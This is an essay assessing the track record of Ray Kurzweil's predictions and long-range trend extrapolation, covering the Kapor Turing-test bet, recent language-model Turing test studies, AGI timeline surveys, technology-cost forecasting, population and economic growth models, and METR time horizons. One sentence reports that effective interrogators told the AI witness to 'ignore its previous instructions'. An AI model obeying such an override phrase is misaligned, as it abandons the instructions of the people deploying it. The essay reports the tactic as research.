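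Luu's 7% for Kurzweil isn't comparable with the other scores because he used a different list of predictions. It is more useful to compare it with the grades he gave other forecasters. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil was about average for his profession. The engineer Steve Yegge got 50%, but Luu had picked him from memory as someone with a good record and admits that this could bias the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. Forecasters can always raise their accuracy by predicting less, and Kurzweil predicted a lot.

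Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He argued that even 30% accuracy is much better than chance for predictions this specific. Several readers asked what the chance rate was, but nobody could give a figure.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Much of the disagreement is about what words mean. Kurzweil predicted that "most portable computers do not have keyboards" and marked this correct, reasoning that music players, cameras and smartphones are computers and outnumber laptops. A critic who pictured a laptop marked it false. Kurzweil has a good argument, because the original passage was about devices that make phone calls and give directions, and touchscreen phones soon made the prediction true by any definition.

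Kurzweil is less convincing on his claim that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", for which he pointed to stacked chips in cameras and some memory. The science journalist John Rennie (2010), in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, replied with a market forecast that such chips would have only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and 6% of the rest.

Rennie's main complaint was that Kurzweil attached doubtful claims to safe ones. In one sentence, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes, which nobody would dispute, and that people would commonly wear them in rings and earrings. A grader could give that sentence full marks, half marks or none. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right gave Kurzweil 10% to 20% on predictions for which Armstrong had given him about half. That reader said he would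 have given a higher score if he had graded each sentence separately.

But splitting sentences into separate predictions can inflate the score. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be "intelligent", able to guide cars, while local roads stayed conventional. Armstrong treated this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored 50% on these two predictions, even though he got the only interesting one wrong.

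Safe predictions also raise the score in other ways. Armstrong told his 2020 volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so even a forecast that people would breathe oxygen would have been rated fully accurate. Their top-rated prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected technology to bring something close to utopia. The second-highest-rated prediction is more impressive. It said that people would have nearly unbreakable encryption and that privacy would still be a major political issue, with almost every move people made stored in a database.

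Rennie thinks even Kurzweil's most admired prediction was fairly safe. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of libraries and databases. But by 1987 the French government had already given telephone customers almost three million Minitel terminals, which they used to look up numbers, book trains and talk to strangers. Kurzweil was right that such networks would spread, but he was not the first to see it.

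Kurzweil says his critics pick out a handful of failures and ignore the rest. That is true of some early reviews but not of Armstrong's, because his volunteers rated the whole set. Kurzweil also says critics don't know what is already on the market, and Armstrong's volunteers may well have missed some products. One reader suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds, which would have been a good test.

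Many of the predictions are connected, but none of these percentages accounts for that. If glasses that display virtual worlds fail to catch on, a dozen predictions about working, studying and meeting friends in those worlds fail too. A total of 147 or 172 predictions therefore contains much less information than it seems to.

### Five predictions up close

In *Where will technology lead us?*, Kurzweil (2002) predicted that "by 2009, computers will disappear." Glasses and contact lenses would write images "directly onto our retinas", and going to a website would mean entering a virtual place. He said much the same at the TED conference in 2005, but changed the date to 2010. In his review, he defends a milder sentence from the 1999 book, which said only that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist. Such displays did exist, and some US Army units used them. But the 2002 prediction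 described ordinary life, and it was wrong, since most people still look at a screen in 2026. Rennie adds that if "disappear" just means that computing moved into phones and other small devices, it had already happened when Kurzweil spoke at TED.

Kurzweil also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second (20 petaflops) by 2009. The fastest machine in late 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.5 petaflops, and IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia started running in 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both were describing the same error, because top speeds were nearly doubling every year, so an eightfold shortfall meant a delay of about three years. I think that is a good result for a forecast made more than a decade ahead.

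The third example is the translating telephone, which lets speakers of two languages talk to each other. Kurzweil said people would commonly use it by 2009. He cited the popularity of Jibbigo, a Spanish-English app that went on sale that October, as evidence, but a few months on the market don't amount to common use. A reader of Armstrong's results wrote in 2020 that translation apps had become practical in ordinary conversation only within the last few years, which makes the prediction about ten years early. The same reader thought nobody could have made the prediction in 1999 by extrapolating from the progress of translation software at the time. On that view, the prediction was bold and, apart from its date, substantially correct.

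His economic prediction did worse. In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, he predicted that by 2009 computing would have produced "continued economic expansion" and that prices would be falling outside the computer industry as well. In 2009 the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s. Consumer prices did fall slightly that year, but the recession and cheaper oil caused the drop.

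In the 2002 remarks, Kurzweil also said that within ten years medicine would be "adding more than a year every year" to human life. He now expects this "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, so the date has slipped by about twenty years in a little over twenty years. His starting figure was also too high. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year per year, while Luu puts it at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up.

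### Computing, medicine and everyday life

Kurzweil does best when he predicts how much computers will be able to do. In the 1980s he wrote that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Many people had doubted that prediction, which had a date and a clear test.

Kurzweil has done much worse on new kinds of devices. Armstrong's 2020 volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, and they rated all five false. These statements were about virtual encounters realistic enough to replace being in the same room, including ones that people could feel. Kurzweil told Fortune that his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 was one of his misses. He also expected carbon nanotube chips to be standard by 2019, but chips are still made from silicon. In the same passage, though, he expected neural networks to do most of the world's computing by then,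 which was early but much closer to what happened than most experts would have guessed in 1999.

Social habits can also change for reasons unrelated to a trend. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote by 2019. That was false in 2019, but the pandemic made it true for a while in 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

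Some of Armstrong's readers suspected that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but expects it too soon. His 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 becomes 2039 if he is always ten years early, or 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Armstrong doubted that the errors follow any such rule. They differ by field, and AI has lately moved faster than medicine or virtual reality. Kurzweil's record is therefore weak evidence for or against the 2029 date, and AI systems themselves are better evidence.

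### The bet with Mitch Kapor

The 2029 forecast has an advantage over the others because Kurzweil agreed in advance with an opponent, Kapor, on how to test it. They bet $20,000 in 2002 through the Long Now Foundation, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, a computer and three people whom the judges don't know. Each interview lasts two hours, so a full trial takes 24 hours of conversation. The candidates may invent life stories. The judges may not have any machine enhancement of their intelligence, which rules out asking an AI for help. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

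- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is hard to meet because even a computer that the judges couldn't distinguish from a person would finish in the top half only somewhat more than half the time, with the help of ties. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine the results. A perfect imitator would probably fail if it had to pass all three trials, but would probably succeed if one pass were enough. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member has to settle such details.

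In *Why I Think I Will Win* (KurzweilAI, 2002), Kapor wrote that the computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. He doubted that a machine could do so without a human body, human emotions and a lifetime of experience.

### Have language models passed?

Language models have passed a shorter version of the Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first appeared in 2025) describes a five-minute game played by 284 students and paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. If the two were indistinguishable, interrogators would choose the machine half the time.

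| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. It doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more intelligent. The interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12% of the games included a test of knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style.

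Questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to identify the machine, which bears directly on Kapor's argument. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe experiences such as love or the wind on their faces. A machine trained on enough descriptions of an experience can discuss it convincingly in a text conversation without having had it.

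Five minutes split between two conversations is still very different from two hours with one candidate. Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version with 205 people, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, and they count GPT-5 as the third system to pass. But those interrogators were ordinary participants. In the shorter games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, and the judges in the Kapor bet can learn these tactics from the study beforehand.

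Other experiments confirm that results depend heavily on the set-up. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews several, including a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified bots correctly 60% of the time, a little better than guessing. In another experiment, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed for human in 49.7% of games, but real people were judged human in only 66%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has also passed a three-party test in Finland, but cautions that passing in one domain is not conclusive.

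Kurzweil has not been quick to claim that his predictions have come true. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he tried the chatbot himself, found it lacking and published the transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

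### A harder definition

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that passing the Turing test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans", as AI Impacts quotes him. He still defined his 2029 prediction by that test in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ray Kurzweil*. Now that language models do well on short versions of the test, he sets a standard that no human meets. According to a Lifeboat Foundation summary of a recent interview, he calls the test an inadequate measure of human-level AI, which he defines as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them.

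Kurzweil deserves credit for tightening his definition, since forecasters under pressure usually loosen theirs. But he now has two ways to be right. He can cite the Turing test if a machine wins the bet in 2029 but makes poor use of its knowledge, or the newer definition if a machine outperforms experts in every field but an alert judge can still recognise it after two hours. He has kept the 2029 date. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that "we really won't be convinced in 2026", and that it might take until 2027 or 2028.

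### What other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). The Metaculus figures are from July 2026 and come from a public forecasting website where anyone can give a date.

| Forecast | Median date | What has to happen |
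|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a text Turing test, does well on two language and mathematics tests, and learns an old video game |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on knowledge and programming tests |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
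| AI experts | 2050 | The same |

The last two dates assume that human-level AI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert considers 80% likely. The overall chance of it arriving by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The forecast dates differ partly because the definitions differ. A system could meet the first definition and still be unable to do most office jobs, while the second requires a dexterous robot. Kurzweil's newer definition is closest to the institute's, and his date is about two decades earlier than the typical expert's date under the institute's definition. His date of 2029 falls between the forecast dates for the two Metaculus definitions.

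For years few AI researchers took Kurzweil's 2029 forecast seriously, and he told Fridman that Stanford "got very alarmed" at it. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. Kurzweil's date is still early by comparison, but several thousand people on Metaculus now give dates close to it.

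## How reliable is trend extrapolation over decades?

Kurzweil's predictions mix extrapolated trends with guesses about what people will buy and use, so we can't tell from his record how well extrapolation works by itself. Researchers can test it directly by hindcasting. They take an old series of prices, hide everything after a certain year, extend the earlier trend by a fixed rule, and compare the result with the hidden data. Because the rule requires no judgement, they can repeat the test thousands of times.

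### Tests on the prices of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts of 62 technologies to compare six proposed laws of progress. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, proposed by Theodore Wright in 1936, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the two were roughly tied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them again and found that their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size.

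Moore's law and Wright's law agree so often because the production of most technologies in the data grew roughly exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals. If production stopped growing, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law, because each further doubling of total production would take longer. Kurzweil plots computing against time alone, so his chart can't show which law is right. The difference will matter if spending on AI chips levels off.

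Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year, and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. A shock in one year affects the cost permanently. Forecasters usually draw a line through all the data instead and assume that costs will return to it after a bad year.

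To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and since the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute τK². The forecaster has also estimated μ from only m noisy years, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

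variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the rate of progress is the larger term.

Suppose yearly noise K is 0.2 and a forecaster uses 20 years of data to look 20 years ahead. The variance is 0.04 × (20 + 20), or 1.6, and its square root is 1.26. A 95% range extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, or about 2.5 on the logarithmic scale, so the technology could end up 12 times better or 12 times worse than the forecast. But if its performance doubles every 18 months, it improves 12-fold in about five years, so even an error that large would put the forecast date off by only about five years.

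### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less often. When they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the real ones.

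The example's K of 0.2 is also low for computer hardware, since the paper's estimates are 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard drives and 0.38 for memory chips. Technologies that improve faster are generally noisier, and the paper's fitted line gives a K of about 0.37 for one that doubles every 18 months. The table applies the paper's formulas to such a technology and converts the 95% range into years.

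| Yearly noise and type of shock | 20 years ahead, from 20 years of data | 40 years ahead, from 40 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0.2, independent shocks | 5 years either way | 8 years either way |
| K = 0.2, correlated shocks | 7 years | 10 years |
| K = 0.37, independent shocks | 10 years | 14 years |
| K = 0.37, correlated shocks | 13 years | 19 years |

The right-hand column is closer to Kurzweil's position in 2005, when he was forecasting 40 years ahead. He had about a century of data, which would narrow those ranges by around a sixth, but only if the rate of progress had been constant. In Nordhaus's data, the rate changed sharply around 1944.

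Computing since 2005 gives a rough check on trend extrapolation. In Nordhaus's data, computing per dollar doubled every 1.1 years from 1995 to 2006. A forecaster who assumed that this rate would continue would have predicted an improvement of about 84,000-fold over the next 18 years. By Kurzweil's own later figures, the improvement was 11,200-fold, so this exponential forecast was too high by a factor of about 7.5, or four years of progress. That error is within the range that the formula allows. Kurzweil's upward-bending curve was too high by a factor of 20.

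Solar panels give a cleaner test because Farmer and Lafond published their forecast in advance. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. They forecast about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. For 2024, their method gives a central forecast of about $0.27, with a 95% range from $0.06 to $1.24. By then, manufacturers were selling panels for little more than $0.10 a watt, so the price had fallen faster than the trend but stayed within the range.

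In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth in solar power use, but warned that they had no good error estimates for this. If that growth continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. Solar use grew much more slowly than the extrapolation, even though panels became cheaper than the trend predicted, because networks, storage and existing power stations also affect how much solar power people can use.

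Kurzweil's argument has the same weak point. A forecaster can predict when a stable hardware trend will reach a given level to within about a decade. But Kurzweil's date can move by decades depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power and which threshold he chooses. He also has to infer what people will do with the computers, and he has no long data series for calculating K at that step. Most of the uncertainty in his dates comes from that inference.

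### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the average rate of progress stays the same. If a forecaster expects a doubling every 18 months for 20 years, but the doubling time lengthens to three years after the first five, the technology ends up 32 times worse than forecast, far outside the 12-fold range in the first example. More data from before the slowdown would have made the forecaster more confident without improving the forecast.

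The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell until about 1980 and then began to rise, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. Farmer and Lafond's own data also contain several clear breaks. The measured errors include the effect of ordinary breaks, which is a good reason to trust them more than a theoretical range. But they can't include the effect of a kind of break that hasn't happened yet, such as chipmakers reaching the physical limits of their main technique.

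The sample also makes progress look more regular than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, petrol and crude oil. They judged this from each complete series, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved at first and then got worse was therefore more likely to be left out. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals and only four are computer hardware. Even in this sample, progress at the longest horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series are long enough to show it.

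The method is also sensitive to the starting year. The average yearly change depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel out, so starting in 1939, as Kurzweil does in his newer chart, raises the estimated rate.

### What happened to older technology forecasts

Price forecasts are easy to check, since anyone can look up the prices. Most long-range forecasts are about events, such as the arrival of a new machine, and somebody has to decide whether the event happened.

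In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, counts it among the most famous and respected works of its kind. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list, and it found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate to the long, steady trends in cost and capability that forecasters could follow in these two fields.

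Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found a similar pattern when they asked experts to grade forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Overall accuracy was "respectably high", but forecasts about collecting and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects, such as new ways to move or destroy things. Both studies support Kurzweil on information technology, his strongest area, but count against his habit of being equally confident about other fields.

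A larger project collected forecasts from many documents and looked for what made some more accurate than others. Carie Mullins (2012) describes how the team gathered and graded them, and Fye and colleagues (2013) analyse the results. Of nine characteristics, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Extending trends predicted the timing of events better than expert opinion did, though more of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. The team also found that forecasters were about as likely to expect events too late as too early, which doesn't support the popular idea that futurists are always too optimistic about dates.

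Attempts to pick the next breakthrough have been less successful. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked as promising and judges its forecasts poor. It suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to new science, and that forecasters would do better to look for components that are already improving quickly, as computer chips have for decades. Kurzweil gives inventors similar advice.

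### Why the records are hard to judge

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed these studies in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants with very long-term aims. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he concludes that we can learn little from the studies because almost all have the same defects.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance, and badly if they gave each one 90%. Few expected anyone to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to be careful.

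The most serious defect is that the studies rarely include a baseline, a simple method that a good forecaster ought to beat. A 1972 forecast said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370, an error of less than 3%. But the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast rise was 53 and the actual rise was about 43, an error of roughly a quarter. Whether this was a good forecast depends on how well simply extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have done. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the baselines that Fye and Mullins used.

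He also paid for Mullins's follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. The study treated every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen. This doesn't suit forecasts about conditions in a specified year, such as the prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was more positive in his 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*. He relied on a project that graded several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov scored well and Heinlein badly, and Karnofsky concluded that the record gives no reason to dismiss long-range forecasts in general. Dan Luu, who wrote his harsher review of futurists partly in reply, thought the graders had been far too generous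 to vague predictions. The same disagreement over how to grade vague predictions separates Kurzweil's 86% from his critics' scores, and more predictions of the same kind would not settle it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these defects by writing the questions himself. Starting in the 1980s, he asked experts to give probabilities for precise questions about world politics, such as whether a country's borders would change. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people often quote as proof that nobody can forecast further ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that the decline was smaller than the claim had led him to assume.

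Tetlock and colleagues (2023) report on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some looking 25 years ahead, about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat people without that expertise even over the longer periods, but specialists on borders did not. So expert knowledge can remain useful for decades in some fields. However, the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and a singularity is by definition a period of rapid change.

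### The day the population was to become infinite

The best-known long trend to fail was in human population growth, and it had held for nearly two thousand years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot extrapolated it in the journal *Science* and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

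They began with a real question about population theory. Biologists usually assumed that animals compete for food, so that growth slows as numbers rise and follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming dangers and producing food, and might therefore grow faster. They wrote this as

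dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical distance between the curve and the estimates was only 7%, and the statistical uncertainty in the final date was five and a half years.

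They supported the date by calculating that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own time to predict it within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110, and Napoleon within 30. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay on the history of growth, similarly claims that an ancient Egyptian or a Roman could have extended the trend in economic output to a date near the early twenty-first century. Much of the apparent improvement from Charlemagne to Napoleon comes from being closer to the date. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before 2026, Elizabeth about 430 and Napoleon about 215, so their errors would have been about a quarter, a quarter and a seventh of the time remaining.

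The next table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, which are rounded.

| Year | Population on the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth on the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

For more than thirty years, the formula's population predictions were too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, there were still more people than the formula predicted. By 2000 its prediction was too high, but only by 12%. Anyone who compared its predictions with the actual population each year would have found that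 the formula worked well for the first forty years.

The slowdown was visible much earlier in the growth rate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, while the formula requires it to keep rising. The total hid this for decades because population was above the curve when growth began to slow. Kurzweil's chart of computing can hide a change in the same way, since the level reflects a century of progress and the current rate is visible only in the last few points.

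The trend broke because women began to have fewer children, not because of famine or any other shortage. The average fell from about five children per woman in the 1960s to little more than two today, as women gained education and contraception and more of their children survived. Von Foerster's equation assumed that a more capable society would always have more children. That was broadly true while better farming mainly meant that more people survived. Once people became richer, they used their new abilities differently, and population figures from the previous two thousand years could not have shown that they would.

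The three did not expect an infinite population. Their choice of a Friday the 13th was a deadpan joke, and they ended by arguing that society should reduce the average family to a little over two children. Family size did fall to roughly that level, though mostly through the choices of individual couples. Two years later they defended the work in an article that distinguished "projections" from "forecasts". A projection describes what will happen if nothing changes. It can be calculated correctly and still not match what happens, so any forecaster whose trend breaks can use this defence.

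A constant growth rate would have predicted world population better than the hyperbola, which assumes that growth keeps accelerating. Population grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1950s. Extending that rate from 1960 gives 9.4 billion people in 2020, about a fifth too many, whereas the hyperbola gives more than three times the true number. In computing, too, the forecaster who assumed that growth would keep accelerating did worse than one who assumed a constant rate.

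### Roodman's model of the world economy

Population growth slowed, but the economy kept growing, and some researchers think that the old pattern continues there. David Roodman, an economist who was then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In its simplest form, his equation is

g = s·yᴮ

where y is gross world product, g is its growth rate, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is anything above zero, a larger economy grows faster and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55.

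Roodman improved on von Foerster mainly by adding chance to the model, so that shocks such as wars, plagues and inventions affect all later growth. He simulated twenty alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had still not exploded by 5000 CE. When the model starts from the real economy of 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the fitted model, growth is practically certain to explode eventually. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still has a median of 2047.

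Roodman's forecast is close to Kurzweil's 2045, even though they used different data. But Roodman found signs that his model was wrong. He repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given year and compared its prediction with the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high compared with the predictions, which suggests that the industrial revolution was more than a random fluctuation. Every figure since 1990 has been lower than the model predicted.

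Roodman's fitted curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies that world output grew about 6.4% in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7% a year. By 2026 the curve implies growth of 8.5%, while actual growth has stayed near 3%. The curve matches the level of output in 2019 but not its growth rate. Von Foerster's population formula likewise matched the level but not the growth rate in 2000. If growth had been 3.7% in 2019 and then sped up as Roodman's equation predicts, output would reach infinity around 2069 instead of 2047.

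Roodman does not believe output can become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and that alone would prevent it. When he adds natural resources to a version of the model, explosive growth uses them up and output collapses. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another great acceleration. In the 2026 paper he presents the model as an "outside view", a historical check on the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and it is more useful for that than for predicting the date of a singularity.

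### Garfinkel's objections to the early data

The acceleration before 1800 depends on estimates rather than measurements. Roodman calculated his first figure, for 10,000 BCE, by multiplying an estimated four million people by $400 each, the assumed cost of staying alive. His next figure is for 5,000 years later. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

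In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues that these data don't support the claim that growth rose steadily from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Growth was clearly faster after the industrial revolution than before it, but the earlier estimates are too poor to show whether it had been speeding up gradually until then. He also collected studies that track population using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, which suggest that farming brought a separate burst of growth in each region where it began. On this evidence, history could consist of a few distinct periods with different growth rates, in which case a smooth curve through all of them would not reflect a real trend.

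Replying in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly argued against a B of exactly 1, where the growth rate is proportional to output, even though any B above zero leads to infinity. He also wanted Garfinkel to state an alternative model precisely enough for a statistical test, since almost any curve will fit if the errors are unrestricted. But he agreed that growth may have come in bursts, and that these may all be in the past. He also admitted that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to an ordinary argument. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

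Roodman's curve has the same problem as von Foerster's formula, and better data would not fix it. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. The early part of the curve therefore reflects the same feedback as von Foerster's, in which more people produced more ideas, more ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. That last step stopped holding in the twentieth century. For the old acceleration to resume, something else would have to turn extra output into extra inventors. AI could do this if companies can buy machines that carry out research, but data on ancient populations are not evidence that they can.

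Economic growth has come in bursts, and another is possible. The economist Robin Hanson described history as a series of exponential growth periods, each much faster than the one before. He inferred from only two past transitions, to farming and to industry, that the economy could double in days or weeks after the next one. But the time between two events is very weak evidence of when a third will come.

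## Do today's AI trend lines answer the objections better?

AI forecasters now rely more on measurements of what AI systems can do than on the price of computing. They most often use METR's time horizon, which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. Because this measure tracks performance directly, it avoids the objection that faster hardware isn't intelligence. Other objections still apply. The data are limited, the tasks differ from real work, and a small change in the curve moves the forecast by years.

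### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a financial program to run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded, but they had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks.

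Each AI system then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the results. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Fitting the curve gives the values of h and β. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Modis used the same S-shaped function to forecast growth, but here it describes one system at one time, so it doesn't imply a limit to progress.

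A 50% horizon doesn't mean the system has an even chance on every task of that length. For example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new measurements.

Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and drew a straight line through the points. Its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

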